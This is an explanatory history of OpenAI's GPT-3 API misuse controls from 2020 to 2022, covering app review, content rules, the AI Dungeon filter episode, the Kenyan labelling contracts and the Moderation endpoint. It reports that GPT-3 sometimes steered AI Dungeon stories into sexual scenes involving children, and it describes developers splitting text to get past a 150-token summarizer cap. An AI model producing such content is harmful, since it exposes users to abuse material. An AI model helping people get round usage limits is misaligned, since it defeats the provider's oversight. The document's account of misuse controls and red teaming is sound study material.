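# OpenAI's API misuse policies and Moderation endpoint, 2020–2022

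## How OpenAI opened its API in stages and reviewed applications

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. In June 2020 it began to offer outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent English on almost any subject. From then until November 2022, it tried to limit misuse of the model mainly by reviewing products before launch, publishing rules on what developers could build, monitoring the text that passed through its servers, and giving developers a free tool for spotting harmful text. The tool was at first a simple content filter, which OpenAI replaced with the Moderation endpoint in August 2022. Most public evidence about these measures comes from OpenAI. The fullest outside account is Shevlane's 2022 doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which drew on 42 interviews with people in AI research, including OpenAI staff.

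### GPT-3, prompts and classifiers

A language model is a program that continues text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a very large body of writing to estimate which token, or piece of text, was likely to come next in any passage. A short word such as "dog" is one token, and longer words take several. The user supplies text called the prompt, and the model adds text called the completion. Shevlane repeats an example from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, in which the prompt opens with an instruction to translate English into French, gives "sea otter" with its French equivalent, and ends with "cheese". A good completion is "fromage". Users could change the task by changing the prompt, without retraining the model, so the same model could also write a product description or a fake news article.

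An API, or application programming interface, is a set way for one program to send requests to another. A developer's software sent a prompt over the internet to OpenAI's computers, which ran GPT-3 and sent back a completion. The developer never held a copy of the model. OpenAI charged by the token. On an application form from the period, it priced a million tokens from davinci, its largest GPT-3 model, at roughly $60. People could also use GPT-3 without writing code by typing prompts into a web page called the Playground.

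Several of OpenAI's safeguards depended on classifiers, programs that sort text into classes, here harmful and harmless. A classifier typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and its user picks a threshold above which text is flagged. Any threshold leaves some errors. A low one may lead to false positives, such as flagging a recipe that tells the cook to kill the heat, while a high one may lead to false negatives, such as missing a politely worded threat. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide which mistake is worse. OpenAI had set its content filter to err on the side of caution and accepted more false positives, according to its March 2021 progress report, *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps*.

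### Why OpenAI kept the model on its own servers

AI researchers had usually published their models for anyone to download. When OpenAI (2020) announced its API on 11 June, it gave three reasons for selling access instead. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations except big companies could have used a downloaded copy, whereas small businesses could afford to call an API. OpenAI could also cut off any use that turned out to be harmful, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

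The third reason came from OpenAI's experience with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 for disinformation, so it released smaller versions first and larger ones later. This was a crude control because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. Other groups also built their own copies while OpenAI was still withholding the larger versions. Shevlane argues that GPT-3 was easier to protect partly because it was so much bigger. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Copying it therefore took far more computing power, and until others managed it, users had to go to OpenAI.

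*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a more general version of the argument. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. If a developer tries to prevent harm by publishing only part of the information, recipients either know too little to use the model at all or know enough to use it however they like. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but users who found substitute code online had a working chatbot. With an API, a company can let people use the tool without giving them the information, so it can set rules, watch for breaches and change its mind.

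Shevlane considers the objection that controlling access in this way concentrates power in a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing a model lets each person use it freely but gives them no say over how others use it. That is a fair answer in principle, but during these years OpenAI wrote the rules, judged the applications and earned money from the ones it approved.

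### What a developer had to do before launch

The API opened as a private beta, which was free for the first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Developers requested access and waited. OpenAI said it started slowly because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology.

People without API access could still use the model through someone who had it. In the summer of 2020, Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access, found a PhD student who would run prompts for him. Shevlane recounts that Porr used the results to publish about one self-help blog post a day for two weeks, and one post reached the top of the forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped because he had made his point. He told Shevlane that nothing in the text itself would have looked wrong to OpenAI. The problem was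 where he posted it and that he did not label it as AI-generated.

Developers with an account could experiment with the API, but they needed a second approval from OpenAI to release a product to the public. OpenAI called this process production review and later App Review. In *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, Tingiris (2021) warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case and that developers could only find out whether it would approve theirs by applying. Tingiris advised them to read the published guidelines before investing much time.

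Shevlane describes three classes of use in those guidelines. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It decided the rest case by case, according to how sensitive the field was. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a forum thread started by Harish, an OpenAI employee explained that developers did not have to name GPT-3 but were banned outright from misleading users into thinking a person had written the responses.

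Developers then filled out OpenAI's Pre-Launch Review Request. They had to describe their product in at most five lines, list the API features it used, estimate how many tokens it would need, and say what kind of customer it was for. They also had to state the longest input a user could enter and the longest output the model could return, list their precautions against misuse, and supply a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show the product handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI promised to approve the request, refuse it, or ask for more information, typically within two business days.

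Reviewers then worked through five questions, which OpenAI listed in the notes to its launch announcement:

- Did OpenAI support this kind of use at the time?
- How open-ended was the product?
- How much harm could it do?
- What would the developer do to deal with misuse?
- Who would be using the finished product?

Much of the review depended on the second question. OpenAI called an application open-ended if its users could easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked, and constrained if its design limited them to a particular task. In Shevlane's account, the most open-ended application was one that simply passed users' prompts to GPT-3 and returned its output. A developer who launched one would have given users the access that OpenAI was restricting.

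Developers could make a product more constrained by having a person check the text before it went anywhere (a "human in the loop"), restricting who could log in, capping the length of inputs and outputs, limiting the product to one topic, filtering the output, or monitoring use. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, did not prevent individual bad texts but slowed mass production. By March 2021, OpenAI was requiring measures of this kind before launch.

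A developer could narrow what GPT-3 did using only text. Shevlane gives the example of a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The developer's software adds each user's question to the end of a fixed template, which contains two mathematics questions with correct answers, then a question about the 1996 US presidential election with a reply declining to discuss anything but mathematics. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it should also refuse the next political question, though this isn't guaranteed. But OpenAI could see incoming prompts, and one employee told Shevlane that the company could use software to check whether a developer was still using the agreed template.

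OpenAI continued similar checks after launch. Staff obtained test logins and tried to misuse the products, a practice known as red teaming. They also ran automated tools over the traffic because there was too much for staff to read. By March 2021, GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day for more than 300 applications. Another employee told Shevlane that OpenAI's working assumption was that developers were "well-intentioned but lazy", so it offered them safety tools that were easy to adopt.

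Project December, a service by the independent game developer Jason Rohrer, failed OpenAI's open-endedness test. It let people customise their own chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI gave Rohrer a choice between diluting the project to prevent possible misuse and shutting it down. Rohrer posted the company's email on 1 September 2021, with the comment, quoted by NDTV, that he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people". OpenAI was acting on what users might do with such a product, but much of what made Project December interesting was that Rohrer had not decided in advance what it was for.

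### A summarizer and a tweet generator

OpenAI usually turned down summarizers that accepted any content a user wished to submit, according to a guideline that developers quoted on the company's forum in *ASR Output Punctuation and Summarization*. The guideline reflected the fact that a user can paste in instructions as easily as an article. *Confused with the use case guideline* describes an exception. OpenAI sometimes approved a summarizer if it accepted no more than a paragraph, which the company set at 150 tokens, and used the content filter to keep out any text labeled "unsafe".

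Under the five questions, such a product was only sometimes a supported use. The cap on input made it less open-ended by leaving little room for elaborate instructions, and the filter reduced the remaining risk. The developer still had to say who the users were and what else would prevent abuse.

The 150-token limit made legitimate products harder to build. The developer who quoted the general rule wanted to summarize business meetings and university lectures, but 150 tokens is roughly a minute of speech. The proposed workaround was an extra classifier to confirm that a transcript came from a lecture or a meeting. The limit could also be circumvented. The developer who quoted the exception asked whether it applied to each request or to everything a user entered, and inferred from another member's answer that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. A third developer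 pointed out that users could upload a document and then ask the model questions about it, which amounts to a summary.

That last remark came from *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a discussion jkane started because they wanted to see applications that had passed. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was mainly for safety, that a high-level summary of the system would be enough, and that the company tried to give feedback when it refused an application so that the developer could fix the product. Developers in the thread still could not tell whether a grey-area product was likely to pass or almost certain to fail.

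OpenAI's position on tweet generators was much clearer. The earliest entry in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026), dated 26 February 2021, records that OpenAI had clarified the "impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators". A length limit doesn't help here, because tweets are short anyway, and a tool that writes finished posts gives spammers most of what they need. Still, the ban's exact scope was unclear. In the forum thread *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, a developer asked whether it covered a writing assistant that only offered suggestions as the user typed. Another member thought not, since the user would be supplying the raw material. *Structured Access*, from January 2022, lists social media posts among the uses that OpenAI decided case by case.

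### From approving products to monitoring text

OpenAI kept revising the rules. On 12 March 2021, two weeks after the entry on tweets, it added detailed requirements for uses it decided case by case, and in August it added material on code generation.

The larger change came in November 2021. On the 15th, OpenAI renamed its "use case guidelines" as "usage guidelines" and added a section of content guidelines. On the 18th, OpenAI (2021) announced the end of the waitlist. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start experimenting the same day, though they still needed approval before launch. The company attributed the change to progress on its safeguards, citing models that followed instructions better, the content filter, and its ability to review applications and monitor for misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022) says that the company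 had gained confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. Neither publication includes a detection rate that an outsider could check.

Until then the guidelines had mostly dealt with kinds of product. The new section dealt with kinds of text, and OpenAI forbade users to generate nine of them knowingly, or to let others do so:

- **Hate:** text that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on identity.
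- **Harassment:** text meant to harass, threaten or bully a person.
- **Violence:** text that promotes or glorifies violence, or celebrates suffering or humiliation.
- **Self-harm:** text that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders.
- **Adult:** text meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, with an exception for sex education and wellness.
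- **Political:** text that attempts to influence the political process, or campaign material.
- **Spam:** unsolicited bulk text.
- **Deception:** false or misleading text, such as fraud or disinformation.
- **Malware:** attempts to generate viruses, ransomware, keyloggers and other harmful software.

OpenAI said it banned adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful from acceptable uses, and that it intended to allow some of the acceptable ones as its filters improved. Filters are also better suited to some categories than others. A classifier has a reasonable chance of recognising hate or a description of self-harm from the words alone, but whether a message is spam depends on how many people receive it and whether they asked for it. Whether a blog post is deceptive can depend, as in Porr's case, on who seems to have written it.

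OpenAI gradually loosened its review of applications in 2022. It simplified the rules on copywriting and article writing in January, turned the review process into App Review with a shorter form on 9 March, and reorganised the rules by category of application in June, with separate requirements for each. By then, OpenAI had found in a pilot study that limits on output length, one of its older safeguards, did little to reduce violations.

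On 25 October 2022 OpenAI began letting developers launch as soon as they had submitted a new App Registration form. It asked them for about two sentences of description and a short, unpolished screen recording. They also had to confirm that the product complied with the policies and that they were sending end-user IDs, which are labels attached to an application's requests so that OpenAI could trace abuse to an individual user. Developers discussed the change in *New Open AI App Review Process*. One recalled long delays under the old system, despite OpenAI's promise of two business days. Another was wary of spending months on a product and learning only after launch that they had misread the rules, which a developer would have found out before release under the old review.

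Fifteen days later, on 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said that it would look for violations using automated and manual methods. The company believed the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers", according to a notice that a developer copied into the thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*.

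The claim that dropping the review would reduce friction needs little proof, but OpenAI offered no evidence with the notice that it would also prevent more misuse. The company did not report how much misuse reviewers had caught before launch, how much they had missed, or how much monitoring had found since. There is a decent argument for the claim, because a reviewer saw a two-minute video that the developer had chosen, while monitoring covers what customers actually do. But OpenAI was already monitoring as well as reviewing, so dropping the review would prevent more misuse only if the company put the time it saved into better monitoring. OpenAI did not say in the notice that it would.

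In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and its rules on content into one policy. Under its *Usage policies* (2023), enforcement began after OpenAI discovered a violation. The company might then ask for changes, and might suspend or close the account if the violations were serious or repeated.

### Where OpenAI still requires approval

Ordinary applications have not needed prior approval since then. OpenAI's current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, requires approval in two situations. One is for model-access intermediaries, which are platforms and other services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. They resemble the bare wrappers that reviewers rejected in the GPT-3 years. OpenAI states that the requirement does not apply to an application merely because its features use an OpenAI model, so the developer of a summarizer can launch without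 approval.

The other situation is use for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already required the company's review and approval for national security and intelligence work. OpenAI has since added law enforcement and the intermediaries, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists both among the changes. OpenAI may also grant a particular partner an exception to some of its other restrictions, based on who the partner is, what it proposes to do, which safeguards apply and what it commits to. The exception covers only that partner and that use.

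## The misuse OpenAI found and the advice it published

### AI Dungeon

The best-documented misuse of GPT-3 in these years took place in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by Latitude, a startup in Utah. A player typed what their character did or said, and the model wrote what happened next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 with an older OpenAI model and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Much of the game's appeal was that players could try anything. Even so, OpenAI had excused Latitude from the filters it required most customers to use, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

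OpenAI told WIRED that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some moderation decisions were difficult "but not this one".

Latitude's account, in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, starts earlier. Latitude says it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to forbid them. Latitude agreed with the rule but said it had very little time to comply. It could adopt OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or quickly build its own. It thought OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out a filter. The two accounts are compatible, since both companies could have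 noticed the problem, but each company presents itself as the one that raised it.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players, Utah Business reported. For some players, the game stopped with a message that the AI did not know what to say. The next day Latitude explained that it was trying to block sexual content involving minors, but the filter also flagged a mention of an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot described another player's screenshot of a warning about a question that mentioned a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy". Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes the filter as a blocklist, or list of forbidden terms, which may explain why ages and words for children triggered it in harmless sentences.

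The filter's mistakes could get players banned because Latitude at first let software issue bans automatically. It later admitted that some of those bans were wrong. Its staff also read players' private stories, which Latitude said it had to do to comply with OpenAI's policy. Many players accepted the ban on sexual content involving children but objected to strangers reading fiction they had never published. Latitude stopped the manual reading in August 2021. Within weeks of the filter's launch, the game's rating on Google Play had dropped from a high of 4.8 to 2.6.

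Latitude also said that many players had not written the offending text themselves. It had fine-tuned its model (trained it further) on a collection of stories, and players found unsafe material in that collection. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, but then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data, so the game kept producing forbidden scenes and some players were losing their accounts over text the model had written.

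Good evidence supports what Latitude said, though the company had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. According to WIRED, players had noticed since the game's early months that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. When a Utah Business reporter first played with safe mode off, a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom quickly became graphic. OpenAI conceded in March 2022 that it had at first seen GPT-3 as an internal research project and had not filtered toxic text out of its training data as aggressively as it might have.

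Further support came from Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021. He wrote about the episode in an October 2025 New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next ran as *Moral hazard*. Adler recalled that users had started some of the sexual scenes and the AI had started others. He also told WIRED that the AI might steer people into erotic role-play they had not intended, according to GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content*.

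Adler's essay adds a reason for the November 2021 ban on adult content, which OpenAI had publicly attributed to technical limits. Adler wrote that the company debated users' freedom for months, and that staff worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. He was writing four years later to argue against OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, so hindsight may have made that worry more prominent in his account.

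It is hard to tell how common any of this was. One player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand of them from four days in April, and searched a sample of 188,000 for sexually explicit words. About 31% contained such words. Adler cites a figure of more than 30%, probably from the same analysis. But a word search counts a passing obscenity the same as a sex scene, and the figure doesn't show how many stories involved children.

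An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that Latitude would now have to use OpenAI's filter. According to Techdirt, the companies agreed on a compromise in August. If a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send it to its own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude's rules still applied, and the game ran more slowly, but players could continue stories that OpenAI would not accept. Others left for NovelAI, a new service built on GPT-Neo, an open model that OpenAI did not control. NovelAI's chat server gained more than 6,000 members within days.

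### What OpenAI said it had learned

Adler also co-wrote *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* with seven others, and OpenAI published it on 3 March 2022. Its main finding was that the misuse OpenAI encountered was often different from what it had feared most. The post does not mention AI Dungeon, but the finding fits that case.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, which are organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion, for example with fake accounts. It had studied malicious uses of AI since 2018. It designed its first rules and detection systems around the risks this research suggested, such as misleading political text from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its model for writing code. By March 2022 OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some promoted dubious medical products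 through spam, and others used the model to roleplay racist fantasies. OpenAI had not expected these uses, or had not expected them to be so common. It admitted it had been slower to act where it lacked a clear policy.

This is useful testimony, because a company has little reason to invent mistakes in its own forecasts. But the count of hundreds of actors is hard to interpret. OpenAI did not define an actor, which could be a person, an account or a company. It also did not say how many users it had checked, so the share who misused the API is unknown. Nor did it break the count down by type of misuse or say how many innocent customers it had stopped by mistake.

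The mix of cases also depends on what OpenAI could see. A racist roleplay is recognisable from the text, but a competent influence operation, like Porr's unlabelled blog posts, may not be. So OpenAI's finding shows that other misuse was more common than it had expected, but not that influence operations were rare. OpenAI itself asked in the post what kinds of incidents it might still be missing.

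People running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI expected others to automate this work with GPT-3, so it capped the length of the model's output. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text in a pilot, and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. It came to believe that short posts that amplify misleading content, or increase engagement with it, could be the greater risk.

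The conclusion is plausible, since a spammer needs only a sentence or two, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. OpenAI didn't report violation rates or the number of customers, or describe a comparison group. It also worked with the customers in the pilot, who were presumably less likely than most to abuse the service. If they behaved equally well with and without a length limit, we would still know little about how the limit affects people who sign up intending to abuse the service.

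#### Tests that did not match real use

OpenAI also complained that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, were poor guides to the problems it saw in practice. Some were too narrow, measuring only gender bias about occupations, for example. Others were too broad and put every kind of harm under "toxicity". Many did not account for who was using the model and for what. Some used multiple-choice questions, although the danger of a language model comes largely from open-ended writing. The prompts in benchmarks often differed from those of real users. Benchmarks also tended to leave out things that mattered to OpenAI, such as erotic text, which it had found to be correlated with misuse, and whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in its prompt.

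Anyone can check most of these criticisms by reading the benchmarks, but only OpenAI could check whether the tests differed from real use, because only it could read the traffic. In response, it developed its own measures of toxicity and classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used the classifiers to remove such text from the data for later models, though it acknowledged that the categories were hard to define and that filtering could introduce new biases.

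#### Whether safety sells

The post is most optimistic about InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow users' intentions. OpenAI had begun this work as research on long-term alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, rather than to attract customers. But developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the new models to the originals. They liked models that stayed on task and were less likely to produce something harmful or false, and they spent less effort writing prompts. OpenAI noticed a similar effect with rate limits, which it had introduced to combat spam but which also helped customers control their spending.

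OpenAI conceded two exceptions. The first is that more powerful systems may take longer to test and align, which means giving up immediate profit. The second is that what is good for a user can be bad for everyone else. OpenAI's example was fully automated copywriting, which helps the people who sell the copy but can fill the internet with machine-made text.

The second exception is larger than OpenAI made it sound. InstructGPT's popularity shows that customers, spammers as well as teachers, value a model that does what they ask, but not that they value a model or filter that stops them from doing what they want. When AI Dungeon introduced such a filter a year earlier, many players cancelled their subscriptions. Safety and usefulness go together fairly well when the harm would fall on the customer, as with a chatbot that insults a shop's visitors. When the customer wants the harmful text,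 either the customer is refused it or someone else may be harmed.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In the same post, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents during 2022. It does not appear to have published any that year. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., October 2025) said OpenAI had begun public threat reporting in February 2024 and had since disrupted and reported more than 40 networks.

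These reports are collections of case studies, much more detailed than anything OpenAI published in 2022. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia using human operators and an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) concerns a group in Cambodia that OpenAI began to investigate after a tip from WhatsApp. In October OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign in Latin America. The campaign ran a sham research centre whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

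OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) bears on the company's change of mind about long and short text. It covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. One generated comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Both mostly requested short comments and images for social media, and the second often requested comments in bulk with a character limit. A cap on output length would hardly have hindered them. However, most of the posts OpenAI traced received little or no engagement. OpenAI put the campaigns in Category One of a scale for how far such efforts spread, meaning they stayed on one platform and did not spread beyond their initial audience.

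That report doesn't include the number of banned accounts or an estimate of how much influence activity OpenAI misses. A count of 40 networks also can't show whether misuse is rising or falling, because the count depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs and which cases it chooses to publish. To show a trend, OpenAI would need to have people review a random sample of conversations at regular intervals, using the same definitions each time, and publish the share that broke the rules.

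OpenAI published something closer to this on another subject in October 2025, when it released figures on how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal thoughts or psychosis. In the essay that DT Next republished, Adler welcomed the figures but complained that without earlier ones for comparison, nobody could tell whether things had improved. He wanted OpenAI to report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already did so for other kinds of safety data.

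### The joint statement of June 2022

Three months after its post on misuse, OpenAI turned its experience into advice for the industry. On 2 June 2022 it published a joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other companies that offered language models through APIs. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out seven practices for companies that provide such models:

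1. Publish rules that prohibit material harm, for example through spam, fraud or astroturfing (faked grassroots support). The rules should name the fields that need extra scrutiny and ban unsuitable uses, such as classifying people by protected characteristics.
2. Build systems to enforce the rules. These may include rate limits, content filters, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.
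3. Reduce harmful behaviour by the model itself, by evaluating it thoroughly, limiting bias in its training data and training it on human feedback.
4. Document known weaknesses, such as bias or a tendency to write insecure code, since prevention will sometimes fail.
5. Build teams with diverse backgrounds and seek opinions widely.
6. Publish lessons about safety and misuse so that others can adopt them.
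7. Treat everyone who works on the models with respect. Companies should set high standards for the people who review text, and hold their contractors to specific standards, such as letting labellers opt out of a task.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave supportive quotes, as did John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. None of the three companies promised to follow the practices. Anthropic said that language models had "significant inherent safety issues". Percy Liang, who directed Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, expressed the clearest reservation. He praised the companies for taking a first step but wanted academics and civil society to help write more detailed norms, and said that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

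The signatories called their practices preliminary and expected them to change significantly. As written, the practices would be difficult to break. The statement does not specify how many requests a rate limit should allow or how many errors a filter may make, and it provides for no penalties or outside inspection. The most important word is "may" in the second practice, which made approval of applications only one of the things that enforcement might include. OpenAI therefore did not depart from the statement when it stopped requiring approval five months later.

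AI21's own rules show that a company could be more precise. AI21 Labs' *Responsible use*, in a version from 2024, lets developers launch without any approval but gives them limits that can be counted:

- Developers must not let software post generated text automatically where more than 100 people might see it. A bot for a seven-person chat channel is fine, but a Twitter bot needs a person to check each tweet.
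- An application with more than 100 users a month must give them a way to report harmful text.
- At least 60 characters of each prompt, or about ten words, must come from the developer and not the user, except with custom models.
- The first person to see generated text must not be led to think that a human wrote it.

The 60-character rule addresses bare wrappers, which OpenAI's reviewers also tried to keep out. The rule is easy to check, but developers can satisfy it with text that constrains almost nothing, such as "Continue the text below in whatever way seems most natural to you." AI21 did, however, tell developers to write text that produced the function they intended. The disclosure rule also has a gap, because a copywriting tool must tell its user that a machine wrote the copy, but the user may then present it to everyone else as their own.

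### The people who labelled the text

OpenAI had recent experience with the issue behind the seventh practice. A classifier learns to recognise abuse from examples that people have read and labelled. In its March post, OpenAI had called protecting these workers' mental health "an industry-wide challenge". *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, described what the work was like at one contractor.

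In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data labellers in Kenya. About three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Karen Hao, a journalist who later interviewed workers in Kenya, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that OpenAI supplemented text from the internet with terrible content generated by its own models, to give the workers a wider range of examples.

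Perrigo reviewed payslips and internal documents and interviewed four of the workers. Their employer's account differed from theirs on several points:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers refused requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

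OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this rate also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

OpenAI confirmed that the workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Its understanding had been that workers could refuse any task without penalty, that their exposure to explicit material was limited, and that they could see a counsellor individually.

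Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, before OpenAI signed the joint statement, so the work could not have violated it. But the conditions OpenAI said it believed were in place are close to those the statement recommends, including the right to opt out. The statement asks companies to hold contractors to standards but does not ask them to check with the workers. That omission matters because the workers' testimony in Perrigo's interviews suggests that, on counselling at least, a contractor's assurances were not enough.

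The contracts ended eight months early. Sama said it withdrew because OpenAI had asked it, in a separate project, to collect images that included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Workers said their managers attributed the withdrawal to TIME's earlier investigation of Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paying projects without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such content, they answered that the work was how they provided for their families.

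## How the Moderation endpoint's classifier was built

### The content filter and its three labels

Before August 2022, OpenAI's customers checked text with the content filter, which was a language model. The developer's software put the text into a prompt that ended with the word "Label:", and the model continued it with one token: 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. OpenAI generally advised developers not to show users text labeled 2.

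The model also returned a log-probability for its label, the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that label. OpenAI's sample code, which robgon-art (2021) copied in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, accepted a 2 only if its log-probability was at least -0.355, a probability of about 70%. Below that, the code treated the 2 as a probable false positive and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more likely. If the model returned neither, the code kept the 2.

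This rule still produced some odd results. In the forum thread *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, a developer had generated a list of animals that included a bee, a duck, a cockroach and a gorilla. The filter labelled it 2 with a log-probability of -0.35437. That is a probability of 70.16%, just above the 70.12% cut-off, so the list counted as unsafe. The first person to reply applied the rule backwards and told the developer that the text was fine, but another member corrected them.

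The filter also had trouble with other languages. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, a developer got a warning about harmless Romanian text and wondered how the filter would treat "cum", Romanian for "how".

A label of 2 also gave the developer very little information about what was wrong. In *Content-Filter JS code*, one developer's program described the label to users as profanity, prejudice, content unsuitable for work, or a harmful portrayal of a group. The publishers of a crime game and a children's tutor would want to treat these kinds of content differently, but the filter gave both publishers the same number.

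### What the endpoint returned

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *New and improved content moderation tooling*, announced the Moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022. A developer sent it a piece of text. According to a copy of OpenAI's early documentation on a Chinese-language site, under the title *适度* ("moderation"), the endpoint returned:

- a score between 0 and 1 for each of seven categories: hate, threatening hate, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, violence, and graphic violence
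- a true or false verdict for each category
- an overall verdict, called "flagged"

In the documentation's sample output, a text scored 0.188 for hate and less than 0.005 for every other category, and the endpoint did not flag it. The endpoint did not block anything, so developers decided what to do with flagged text. They could also ignore the flags and set their own thresholds, but OpenAI warned them not to read the scores as probabilities. OpenAI also planned to keep updating the model, which could make those thresholds out of date.

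The endpoint was free for text sent to or generated by OpenAI's API. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) reported that developers could pay to check other text, and gave the example of NGL, an anonymous messaging service for young people. OpenAI's launch post now rules out other text, as did the early documentation, so any paid option probably did not last long.

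Some developers preferred the old filter. In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, one tried an obscene insult on both tools. The filter labelled it 2, while the endpoint gave it low scores in every category. The developer called this a regression, but another considered it an improvement because people hear such language on television. The endpoint's scores may have been low partly because OpenAI had built an eighth category, harassment, but held it back for further work.

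OpenAI has since added that category and several others. The current model dates from September 2024 and has 13 categories, some of which also cover images, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains that OpenAI calibrated this model's scores to reflect how likely a text is to belong to each category.

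### Deciding what counts as undesired

The team behind the endpoint also wrote a paper on how they built its classifier. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, begin with a taxonomy of five categories. They divide three of these into levels of severity, with higher numbers for worse text:

| Category | Undesired | Acceptable |
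|---|---|---|
| Sexual (S) | S3: involves minors; S2: depicts acts that could be illegal in real life; S1: other erotic text | S0: medical or educational text |
| Hate (H) | H2: threatens or calls for violence; H1: derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | H0: neutral mentions of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment |
| Violence (V) | V2: extremely graphic violence; V1: threats or support for violence | V0: neutral depictions in context |
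| Self-harm (SH) | Graphic descriptions or support | |
| Harassment (HR) | Text that may torment or annoy real people, or make harassment likelier | |

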